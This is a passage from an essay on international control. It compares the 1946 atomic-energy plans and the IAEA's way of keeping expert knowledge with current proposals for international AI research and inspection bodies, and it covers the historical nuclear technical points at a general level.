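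The distinction sorts research by what the researchers want to learn, not by how dangerous it is. Los Alamos developed the implosion method during the war because plutonium would not work in the simpler gun-type bomb. Implosion is a way of assembling the material, so it falls among the questions Oppenheimer wanted the agency to study, and it improved the weapon far more than a better fuse would have. An agency would need to know about a discovery of that kind, which is also the kind that would help a bomb-maker most.

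He expected the work to be small and thought the public discussion had given explosives research much too much prominence. One or two laboratories "poking around" on fundamentals would probably be enough, for instance by testing ideas for exploding a denatured material. The agency might decide for ten years at a time that nobody had any ideas and that it did not care to make explosions five percent more efficient. He still thought the charter should allow the agency to do the research and forbid it to national agencies, which could use it only for war.

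This differs greatly from Baruch's picture of an agency whose knowledge gives it power. Two small laboratories with permission to do nothing for a decade could monitor a slow-moving field that nobody else could legally enter. They would have struggled to keep up with a well-funded national program. Oppenheimer could recommend them because the agency would hold the material that such a program needed.

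#### No ban on thinking

Oppenheimer disagreed with the American working paper on one point. He did not think it worthwhile to forbid people to think about atomic explosives, partly because such a ban would be hard to enforce. He wanted to prohibit only work that required significant quantities of nuclear fuel. He expected general staffs to go on brooding about targets and bombers whatever a treaty said. He would implore them to stop but hesitated to forbid it.

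On these terms the agency could expect to be the first to test a new kind of bomb, because its control of the fuel would stop others from testing, but it could not be sure of being the first to think of one. A national laboratory might legally work out a design on paper and tell nobody. The arrangement was sufficient as long as a paper design was of little use without a test and testing required fuel. A similar rule for AI would restrict large training runs and leave theory unrestricted. It would work only until theory showed how to get dangerous results from small runs.

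Because an international agency would control the fuel, he could also recommend openness about the explosives themselves. He thought that under such an agency, knowledge of explosives would be more dangerous if confined to a few than if it spread. Secrecy would also hardly be possible in an international undertaking. He wanted to plan for teaching this knowledge, so the agency's lead was meant to be brief.

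He closed with a broader argument for openness. People start working on a problem because they read or hear about it and become excited, often well before anyone could show that they needed the information. Under national programs, large areas would remain secret, even if several nations were keeping the same secrets from one another. This loss of spontaneous interest was his decisive reason for expecting peaceful uses to develop better under international cooperation, and he called the diversion of effort into weapons secondary. He thought research was the easy part of international control because scientists had always cooperated internationally. He also proposed judging any plan by whether it preserved freedom of research, because he thought no plan built on forbidding inquiry could survive in the end. A total ban on studying explosives would have failed that test, so he proposed a narrower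 ban on using the fuel.

### The majority plan and the Soviet reply

The UN commission had already endorsed the mandate in its first report, on 31 December 1946. The report called for an agency with "positive research and developmental responsibilities" that would keep it at the forefront of atomic knowledge. Only the agency would be allowed to do atomic research "for destructive purposes". Pure science and publication would remain free, provided that no dangerous use or purpose was involved.

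That wording weakened the consultants' "red light", which spared inspectors from having to prove intent. A ban on research for destructive purposes makes intent part of the offense. Two teams could measure the same property of plutonium, one for a reactor and the other for a bomb, and only the second would break the rule. Oppenheimer's version, four months later, depended on whether a laboratory held significant quantities of nuclear fuel, which an inspector could measure.

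Working groups spent three months of 1947 on detailed proposals. A press report of 27 August, *Seven States Agree on Plan*, named the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, China and Brazil as supporters. Under the plan it described, an agency would make the final decision on what military research to outlaw. The commission adopted its second report at meetings on 10 and 11 September, with the Soviet Union opposed and Poland abstaining, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947).

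The majority chose to prohibit weapons research. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) summarizes the provision as "prohibited to nations and persons", so the ban would have covered individual scientists as well as states. The research chapter also dealt with freedom of research, the elimination of secrecy, and restrictions on the agency itself. If the ban extended to work done with pencil and paper, it would have faced the enforcement problem that Oppenheimer had described in April.

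The Soviet Union had submitted its own plan on 11 June 1947. It relied on an international commission that would carry out periodic inspections and special investigations, and this commission too would have a research role. The UN Atomic Energy Commission index lists research and development among the proposed commission's activities, and the pages on the Soviet plan also cover laboratories, help to other nations and the exchange of scientific information. Both sides therefore accepted that an overseer might do research, though they disagreed about almost everything else it should do.

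The Soviet plan left little room for research on explosives. The ban Gromyko had proposed in 1946 would have required states to destroy all atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months. An international laboratory that set off test explosions would have been an odd exception to that ban.

Gromyko objected to the American approach at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), on 16 June, still insisting that a ban must come before control. He described the agency in the Baruch Plan as "a sort of international trust" in which American financial and industrial monopolies would give the orders. Wu records that he had earlier called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would lead the agency to interfere in the internal life of states.

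He was attacking ownership, management and the order of events, and the complaint about American control applies especially to explosives. Baruch wanted to recruit the Authority's staff for proven competence, and internationally only "so far as possible". In 1947 nearly everyone with proven competence in atomic explosives had worked on the American project. Soviet scientists would have had to give up weapons research, while the only laboratory allowed to continue it would have depended on people from Los Alamos. A Soviet government that distrusted the United States had reason to see this arrangement as continuing the American monopoly.

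### Why the agency would have started behind

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that the United States release information to the Authority in stages, rather than hand over its knowledge of weapons at the start. When the Authority took up a subject, it would receive all the practical and theoretical information bearing on it. It would begin with raw materials, so it would need information about those first. If the charter put off research on explosives until "a late date", the United States could keep the technical details of weapons until then.

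The consultants based the early steps on an existing classification of the secrets. In December 1945 a committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer, had sorted the wartime project's secret information into three classes. The committee recommended releasing the first class at once and the second eventually, for the sake of America's long-term security, and keeping the third secret as long as there was no effective international control. The consultants found that the UN negotiators needed only facts that were already public or in the first class, plus about a third of the items in the second. These were mostly theoretical and descriptive, and involved almost no practical know-how.

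Baruch tied disclosure more firmly to ratification. He offered the negotiators the information they needed for a reasonable understanding of the American proposals. Further disclosure would have to wait until states had ratified the treaty, and would then continue as the stages of control advanced.

There were good reasons for caution. Information given to an agency with an international staff could soon reach every member government, including one acting in bad faith. Los Alamos, the bombs and the production plants would also be closed, transferred or matched elsewhere gradually, on a negotiated schedule, so the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed partway through.

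But this schedule postponed the knowledge that was supposed to justify the dividing line. The consultants wanted the Authority to permit small research reactors running on denatured fuel from its earliest days, which was a modest risk because each would use so little fuel. Power reactors were to follow within a few years. The consultants expected research in the meantime to show which designs were safe, but if work on explosives came later still, that research would not settle whether the fuel could explode. Until the Authority did that work, it would have had to rely on what the United States told it.

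Overseeing the United States would have been harder still. For several years the Authority would have been responsible for controlling atomic weapons while the United States owned the world's best weapons laboratory and chose, within the agreed stages, what to reveal. The Authority could have done some useful checking without knowing anything about bomb design. The consultants suggested that it might keep accounts of the American production plants from an early stage, which would help show whether material was missing. But it could not have judged whether the Americans had found a way to make bombs with less material, or with a different one. An AI overseer would start with the same handicap if it began work while companies kept their unreleased models to themselves.

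The consultants warned that too much caution about disclosure might prevent the Authority "from ever coming to life", since it could not take responsibility for the world's security without mastering the technology. They also promised that there would be no more secrets about atomic energy once the plan was in full operation. Oppenheimer's 1947 call for complete openness fits that final stage but gives no guidance on how an agency should operate in the years before it.

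### The hydrogen bomb as a test case

The hydrogen bomb is a good test of what these duties would have required, because it was the largest discovery about atomic explosives after the plan. It gets much of its power from fusing light nuclei. One of its fuels is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that industry can extract from ordinary water.

Read literally, the consultants' duty to be first to know covered the hydrogen bomb, since deuterium would be another material that lent itself to dangerous uses. Studying the bomb also falls on the permitted side of Oppenheimer's distinction, because whether light nuclei can explode at all is a question about what is possible. He wanted the agency to be free to explore any scheme for using light nuclei that nobody had proved unsound on paper. Edward Teller and others at Los Alamos had studied a hydrogen bomb during the war, when Oppenheimer was director,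 and in 1947 nobody had shown it was impossible.

It is less clear how far the agency would have had to take its research. It could have learned a lot from paper studies. Calculations in 1950 strongly suggested that the design Teller had favored would fail, and in early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better one. From then on, well-informed physicists had good reason to believe that a hydrogen bomb would work. The United States confirmed this in November 1952 with a test explosion about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

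To revise its safeguards for the hydrogen bomb, the agency would have needed only what physicists could work out in 1951. It could not have controlled the world's water, a source of fuel for hydrogen bombs, so it would still have relied on guarding the material for the fission bomb that sets one off. But smaller amounts of uranium or plutonium would have become worth worrying about. The United Nations commission thought periodic inspection sufficient for small research reactors unless the fuel in an area reached "military significance". Enough stolen plutonium for two or three fission bombs might not decide a war unless each could set off a hydrogen bomb, in which case the agency would have had to lower its limits. A strong suspicion that a hydrogen bomb was feasible would have justified lowering them without a test.

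Oppenheimer, however, had said that security could not rest on unanswered questions that experiments could answer, and the question that remained after 1951 was one of these. Applied strictly, his principle would have required an international agency to set off the most powerful explosion in history to confirm something it already had good reason to believe. He gave no rule for deciding when a calculation was enough. The duty the consultants gave the agency is easier to limit, because it was to know where the line should go, and in this case the agency could have moved the line without testing the bomb.

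Two small laboratories that were allowed to be idle might have missed the idea. Nobody found a workable design between 1947 and 1950, and an agency could reasonably have concluded during those years that little was happening in the field. It would have had the best chance of hearing about the new design promptly if it had people at Los Alamos, where Teller and Ulam worked. But under staged disclosure, an Authority that had postponed its own explosives research would have had no right to the technical information there.

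## Proposals for an international AI body that does frontier research

Researchers, campaigners and a few lab leaders have proposed international AI bodies that borrow from the 1946 plan. Some want an international laboratory without a monopoly, while others would give one laboratory the exclusive right to build frontier models. Few propose having the same staff do both research and inspection, as the Atomic Development Authority was meant to. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, puts joint research and the enforcement of limits under separate headings. It lists four possible hybrids, none of which combines a research program with monitoring.

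### Why an overseer might want its own models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains the AI proposal closest to the consultants' argument from knowledge. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the study of the Baruch Plan. The paper says an international body with cutting-edge models could give experts "a head start in studying the kinds of threats" that other AI systems would pose. The body could also use its models to fix security holes in critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns, and monitor compliance with AI rules.

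A capable model could read far more of a lab's code and training records than a human staff could, so an overseer with weak models might miss things that one with strong models would find. This use of the technology for monitoring has no counterpart in 1946, since owning a reactor does not help anyone search another reactor.

Ho and colleagues thought the head start would matter most if training became so cheap that many groups could build dangerous models. They cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years. An overseer that studied the first version would have most of that time to find out what such models can do and prepare defenses. It would only need to be ahead of the later groups, so access to a frontier lab's model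 would serve nearly as well as training its own. But that access would give the overseer no lead over the frontier lab, the organization it would most need to check.

The paper contains another argument for hands-on work, although it is presented as a worry about independent safety institutes. The paper suggests that safety researchers may understand training better if they work close to the people doing it. Oppenheimer thought much the same about atomic techniques. This supports putting the overseer's staff near frontier development, but they could get that experience inside another organization's lab.

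Ho and colleagues also saw political uses for an international developer. It could offer its technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. It might also ease competition between states, because falling behind would matter less to a country that could share in the developer's models. The 1946 consultants hoped that shared development would reduce rivalry too, but they did not expect it to work while nations kept their own dangerous programs.

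Designs for such a body can connect research and inspection in three ways:

- **Joined agency:** one body does frontier research and uses what it learns to check others, as in the 1946 plan.
- **Separate institutions:** one body builds frontier models, and another inspects it along with everyone else.
- **Single project:** one international laboratory replaces its rivals, and inspectors look for anyone still doing forbidden work outside it.

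### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions without recommending any particular set. One, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or acquires advanced models and distributes them. They cited precedents including the Atomic Development Authority, the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel, and Gavi, the international partnership that supplies vaccines to poorer countries.

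Member states would pool money, which the Collaborative could use to buy access to frontier labs' models or to pay the labs to develop suitable systems. It would adapt models to countries that private developers serve badly, and would probably also do safety research. The members might exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, or require every member to accept common rules. Other labs could continue their work as before.

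The Collaborative therefore shares the Authority's role as a holder of dangerous technology and relies on part of the argument from knowledge, but it has no monopoly. A body that buys its models from the labs cannot expect to know about a new danger before they do. If it also monitored the labs, it would be checking its own suppliers, and a lab that disliked its findings could refuse to renew the contract.

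The Collaborative would also have a limited role in oversight. Ho and colleagues suggested that its models could help monitor compliance, but they otherwise gave oversight to a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards and perhaps inspect large data centers. The main link between the two would be that states accepting the standards get access to the Collaborative's technology. The design mostly keeps research and oversight in separate institutions, with some features of a single agency that does both.

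They also had doubts about the Collaborative. A model powerful enough to defend against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous if stolen, and distributing its benefits widely would make theft more likely. They left open whether any body could share the benefits widely and still keep the model secure.

### Laboratories on the CERN model

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the other common model. European governments built it together because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and small countries. According to Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, favored a CERN-like body for AI.

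The AI Safety Project, another institution that Ho and colleagues described, follows this model. Governments that took the risks seriously would probably start it together with frontier labs and civil society groups, and membership would widen later. It would have engineers and a large supply of compute, and would study how to make advanced AI reliable and hard to misuse. The labs would provide models under negotiated agreements.

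Such a project could do a lot without training frontier models. Its researchers could design tests by sending a model questions and studying its answers. To study a model's internal workings, they would need its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but Ho and colleagues thought an older model might be enough. They were less sure that companies would grant enough access, since a visiting researcher could copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the model. They also worried that the project would draw safety researchers away from the labs that needed them, and suggested joint appointments to address this.

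*International AI Institutions* describes several other research bodies, which differ mainly in membership:

| Proposal | Members | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UN AI Research Organization | United Nations | AI for public purposes, with basic research on better techniques as a second aim |
| Neutral hub for AI research | Like-minded states at first, eventually all states | Fundamental research, social risks, norms and training for researchers |
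| Multilateral AI Research Institute | The United States and like-minded allies | Joint research and scientific exchange, including on risks and governance |
| Open supercomputing facility | The United States and allied countries | Open-source AI, using at least 100,000 advanced chips |
| European AI megaproject | European laboratories around a central headquarters | Research done mostly in the member laboratories |

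These bodies would work alongside other labs and have no power to inspect them. The proposals assume, as the consultants did, that scientists will join an organization that offers interesting research. A government could borrow the bodies' staff as inspectors, but a charter for research alone would not give those inspectors the right to enter a company's offices.

### An inspecting agency beside an allied laboratory

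Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes assigning research and inspection to different institutions. The paper, from the University of Cambridge, first appeared online in 2025. It calls for an International AI Agency, an agreement controlling advanced chips, and a US-led partnership to train frontier models, all building on national regulation.

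The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centers. Countries that failed to meet its standards could not import the best chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and share the technology's benefits, but it would not train frontier models. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

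The partnership would include American allies in Europe and Asia, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield modeled it on the program that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the cost and the United States led. The United States would make the final decisions. The allies could object or leave, but probably would not get a vote.

The partners would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, because buyers would already have claimed the current one. They would build a cluster of these chips in the United States, guarded by US national security agencies, and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation. Belfield estimated that each generation needs roughly ten times as many chips as the last. At that rate, the open supercomputing facility in the table would soon be too small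 for frontier work.

Chipmakers would sell their best chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. The partnership would pass on older chips to licensed users. No law would require other labs to stop, and private labs could join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Belfield estimates that the number of Western frontier projects might fall from about four to one. The partnership would have a monopoly in practice through control of scarce chips, as the Authority's lead would have come partly from control of uranium.

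Belfield has a good reason to think chips could serve the purpose uranium served in the 1946 plan. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control arrangement. The scheme would also give inspectors something like the consultants' "red light", because if the partnership bought nearly all the best chips, a large cluster elsewhere would attract attention whatever its owner was doing with it.

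The agency would inspect the partnership, the transfer of its models and the companies licensed to use them. Belfield does not argue that inspectors must be leading researchers. The members of a joint project would have to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could show some of that information to outsiders without revealing how to build the model. An overseer could then learn about frontier work without doing it, but only if the members' records are honest and complete.

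The design depends on compute remaining the main source of progress. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or training spread over many sites made huge clusters unnecessary. An inspector counting chips might not notice that change. The agency would have to learn of it from the partnership, the security institutes or its own researchers, so the argument from knowledge applies again once the supply of chips stops being a reliable guide to progress.

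China is a more immediate problem. Belfield calls a joint American and Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable", because the risk of theft would be too high. He expects other countries to object to the partnership, and hopes to reassure them with inspections and redacted test results. Gromyko made similar complaints about American control under the Baruch Plan, even though that plan offered the Soviet Union membership. China would be outside Belfield's partnership, and its government would have to believe that inspectors could understand and report on the most closely guarded data center in the United States.

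Belfield compares the partnership with private and purely national projects on seven criteria. He ranks it first on five, including legitimacy and safety. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These are his own judgments, but ranking it last on feasibility seems right. American companies would have to give up some independence, and the US government would have to share a technology that it might prefer to keep.

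### A single project with a legal monopoly

Other proposals borrow the idea of a monopoly directly from the 1946 plan. Daniel Dewey suggested an international project with the exclusive right to do hazardous AI development, and named the Baruch Plan as his model. According to *International AI Institutions*, he also admitted that such a project might be politically impossible.

Andrea Miotti proposed a Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. MAGIC would be an international organization doing safety-first research on advanced AI, and "the world's only advanced and secure AI facility". Countries would also impose a worldwide moratorium on training any model above a compute threshold, a set amount of training compute. Labs could still build smaller models.

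MAGIC follows the Authority more closely than the Collaborative does. It would remove the most dangerous work from competing companies and nations. The moratorium would provide a "red light", because any training run above the threshold would be a violation, whatever its purpose. If better methods allowed a dangerous model to be trained below the threshold, MAGIC's researchers might discover this in their own work and warn governments to lower it.

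But the monopoly would not automatically give MAGIC a lead. The Authority would have inherited its lead from the United States government, whereas the best AI models are held by companies. Those companies' staff could refuse to move to an international laboratory. A moratorium would stop the companies from training larger models, but MAGIC would still need their models and experience to begin at the frontier.

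MAGIC would also be more secretive than the agency Oppenheimer wanted, because it would share breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. Oppenheimer's plan for openness relied on control of nuclear fuel. Openness would be riskier with AI, because anyone who obtained a finished model could run it on ordinary commercial computers. But secrecy would make MAGIC hard to check, so governments would need inspectors who understood its work and did not answer to its managers.

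People who invoke the Baruch Plan today do not necessarily want such a laboratory. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is campaigning for a treaty between the United States and China to prevent serious misuse of AI and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a fundraising appeal from around the start of 2026, he argues that a treaty would fail without both countries, even if a hundred others signed. He draws on the 1946 concern about national rivalry and seeks to end the race by agreement, but the appeal includes no design for a research agency.

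Guerreschi lists prominent people who have spoken in favor of the Baruch model, including Bengio and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Bengio called it "an important avenue to explore" in a 2024 podcast. His remark supports investigating international control but does not commit him to an overseer with its own frontier laboratory.

The best-known proposal from lab leaders was for a body that would inspect AI companies but leave the research to them. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI called for an equivalent of the IAEA for superintelligence. It would "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", and could restrict how widely developers deployed a system. This arrangement suits lab leaders, but it would also be easier to set up than a body that took over their research.

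### Objections to an international laboratory

Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks the United Nations is poorly suited to host an AI research center. A few countries and companies have most of the expertise and compute, so he would leave the center to a group of advanced, like-minded countries, or to companies and research institutions with government funding. He thinks the UN could do more good by working on technical standards and ethics and by helping developing countries.

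This is a strong objection to a UN AI Research Organization, but not to the allied partnership, which Belfield designed for much the same reasons. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who wants the research body to be the overseer as well. A club of advanced allies might manage frontier research, but countries outside it would have little reason to trust its inspectors. A UN agency would have a better claim to inspect everyone, but more trouble getting the staff and computers. Separating research from oversight avoids this difficulty, but the inspectors then depend on others for much of their expertise.

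Nabil also doubts that UN members agree enough about AI risks to run a single agency. When the General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023, five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China. Belfield answers critics of an IAEA for AI by arguing that the leading states already agree that frontier models could threaten national security. He expects tests of real models to settle some of the other disputes. Such evidence may help, but the American and Soviet governments agreed about the bomb's power and still could not agree on who should control it.

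Kaushik and Korda, whose criticism appears in *International AI Institutions*, think a Manhattan-style project would not suit AI safety. The wartime scientists had one goal, whereas "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. Ho and colleagues would rely on exceptional leaders to choose the most important questions. That is a weak answer if the laboratory has to solve AI safety. An overseer has an easier task because it could follow several approaches and learn enough to judge what companies tell it.

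Others object to concentrating so much power. Belfield accepts that his partnership would be more bureaucratic than competing companies and might discourage different approaches. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in a few companies, and that elected governments would be easier to hold to account than companies. He would add oversight by courts and the US Congress, but American courts and legislators would offer only weak protection to people in countries outside the partnership.

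In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected governments to create several overlapping institutions, because no single body could handle every problem. None of the institutions in such an arrangement has authority over the others. This suits a design with a separate laboratory and inspectorate, but both charters would have to require them to share information. Otherwise the laboratory could discover a new danger and have no obligation to tell the inspectors.

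### What governments are asking for

Governments have not adopted any of these designs. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI risk management framework within a year. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Neither report mentions an international body doing its own frontier research.

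Participants at the summit suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up shared regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic amount of computing power, according to Xinhua. Researchers in poorer countries could use these pools to test models, but participants did not propose them for use by an oversight body.

The Paris Call of 9 November is more detailed but also has no research arm. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, more governments than in early reports. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of testing tools and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents.

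The signatories' only commitment on new international arrangements was to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", in a passage about sharing incident reports. They also wrote that no state, company or international organization could manage all the risks alone. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain, one of the signatories, now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (Libnanews, 2026) reported.

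The Paris signatories support research on how to test models, and they want the existing network of government evaluators to make its methods easier to compare and share. That network could become the technical staff of an international inspectorate, much as Belfield proposed. This would not give the inspectorate its own frontier models, and the companies promised to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

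The United States, whose cooperation Belfield's partnership would need most, has favored a lighter approach. In September 2026, AI executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so his successor will have to pursue the one-year deadline.

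## How the IAEA stays competent without weapons research

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without the research mandate that the 1946 consultants thought essential. It does no research on atomic explosives, and it does not run power reactors or enrichment plants. In 2025 its staff carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Much of the expertise behind this work comes from governments, which lend the agency laboratories, instruments and people. The hardest test of this borrowed expertise was Iraq's secret bomb program of the 1980s, part of which took place at a site that inspectors visited twice a year.

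### What the agency may do

The IAEA Statute, the agency's charter, rests on the sovereign equality of its members, and the agency cannot inspect a country without its consent. The Statute lets the agency encourage research on peaceful uses of atomic energy and apply safeguards. Article XII gives inspectors access at all times to the places, people and data connected with safeguarded material, but in practice each state's safeguards agreement sets narrower limits. By June 2025, 191 states had such an agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

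Most of these agreements follow a standard text for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970, under which all but five members promise to have no nuclear weapons. A state reports all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing, sampling, sealing and filming. They must detect in good time whether a significant quantity of material has gone to weapons or to "purposes unknown". Inspectors who find material missing do not have to show that anyone is building a bomb, so they need to understand much less about bombs. The consultants' "red light" would have helped the Authority's inspectors in the same way.

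The founders also had no weapons laboratory to give the agency, because the nuclear-armed states kept theirs. The Statute requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not further any military purpose, and a program of explosives research would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The rules still depend on some knowledge of weapons. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could build a bomb with far less and that the agency should cut its figures to about an eighth. The agency, which had no experiments of its own to settle the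 argument, kept its figures.

Neptunium, a by-product of reactors, comes closer to what the consultants feared. The standard agreements do not cover it, but weapons scientists concluded that it could also sustain a nuclear explosion, and in 1999 the agency's board set up voluntary monitoring of separated neptunium. The agency was not the first to know about the danger, and it could respond because states with weapons programs shared the finding and few plants separate neptunium. If those states had kept quiet, the agency would probably have continued to ignore the material.

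### Laboratories, instruments and people

The agency's own laboratories are at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, on a site that opened in 1962. Eight work on peaceful uses of nuclear technology in fields such as food and agriculture, human health and environmental monitoring, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes modernisation of its laboratories*. Two more serve the inspectors: one measures uranium and plutonium from declared plants to check that a state's accounts are right, and the other looks for traces of undeclared work in dust and other environmental samples.

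According to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, Seibersdorf analyzes nearly all the nuclear material samples but can handle at most a fifth of the environmental ones. Outside laboratories analyze the rest. When the paper appeared, inspectors were collecting about 600 environmental samples a year, twice as many as a decade earlier. The full network, which also handles nuclear material, now has 26 qualified laboratories at the European Commission and in 13 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. To keep the results comparable, the IAEA regularly has the laboratories measure the same materials and compares their results.

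Many of the inspectors' instruments come from support programs, through which governments pay for work on problems that matter to the agency. In the year to June 2025, 23 states and the European Commission were contributing to 281 tasks under these programs. Germany delivered software for a handheld gamma-ray detector. The United States supplied a system that measures the enrichment of uranium in a cylinder without an inspector present. Sweden and Finland helped test a robot that checks spent fuel under water by the faint light the fuel gives off. Member states are also helping the agency prepare for molten salt, pebble bed and floating reactors while designers can still change the plans. The consultants wanted the Authority to build plants that were easy to check, and the agency gets part of that advantage by advising the builders.

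A biennial research and support plan lists what the safeguards department wants from these programs. In the same year, the department's staff held 41 meetings with 22 of the programs to review current and proposed work. The agency is in effect a customer for research. It has to know enough to specify what it needs and to tell whether the product works, which requires less knowledge than inventing the product.

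Governments also lend the agency "cost-free experts" and pay their salaries, so the agency can get specialists it could not afford or would not need for long. Other experts contribute from home. Specialists from 13 states and the European Commission helped the agency define a model secret nuclear facility, including how long it would take to process a significant quantity of material and what equipment, industry and know-how it would need. Analysts use this model to estimate how fast a particular country could acquire bomb material by each possible route. They sort the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer, and concentrate inspections on the short ones. The consultants had argued that inspectors cannot look for a method they have never heard of, and in this case outside experts tell them what to look for.

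The agency has only a few hundred inspectors. New inspectors take a six-month course in ten modules. Eleven people finished it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven began it in March. The department ran 78 training sessions across all subjects, 34 of them outside Vienna and mostly at member states' nuclear facilities. The IAEA concedes that these courses rely heavily on facilities and staff provided by governments.

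Most professional staff do not stay for a whole career. The Statute requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum, and service is normally limited to seven years, with exceptions. Rotation lets people of more nationalities serve and brings in people who have recently worked in the industry. It addresses the consultants' worry that inspectors' knowledge would become outdated, but it also means the agency has to keep replacing people just as they become good at the job.

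### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors came twice a year to its Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi physicists were developing machines to enrich uranium for a bomb. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, valued the whole effort at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion and estimated that it employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Both served on the inspection teams that went in after the 1991 Gulf War.

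The machines were calutrons, which the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Iraq began from unclassified wartime data. A calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply. At the same energy, the radius of an atom's path varies with the square root of its mass, so the radii for uranium-235 and uranium-238 differ by about 0.6 percent. In Iraq's larger machines, with a radius of one meter, the two beams would be about 13 millimeters apart after half a turn, far enough for a collector to catch them in separate pockets. The method needs many machines and a great deal of electricity, and the Americans dropped it once their diffusion plant worked.

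The method was therefore neither new nor secret, so the case is a good test of the argument from knowledge. An agency with its own laboratories might have done better if inspectors missed the calutrons out of ignorance, but not if they missed them because they could not enter the buildings.

There is strong evidence that inspectors lacked access. The areas Iraq had declared covered little more than a quarter of Tuwaitha, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a member of the agency's team. Routine safeguards applied only to declared nuclear material, so inspectors had no grounds to enter a building that officially contained none. The agency could have demanded a special inspection, but it had never done so anywhere. Davis and Kay found no record that any NPT member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied data to justify it. Governments did not offer the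 agency intelligence in those years, and its directors would probably have refused it.

Mistaken beliefs also played a part. Davis and Kay say the agency, national intelligence services and independent experts all made a major error in failing to consider calutrons. Some specialists found the program hard to believe even after inspectors had started to uncover it. They remembered an inefficient wartime process and did not allow for 45 years of progress in electronics. Iraqi engineers used microprocessors, fiber optics and computer-aided manufacturing, and designed their machines to run more than half the time.

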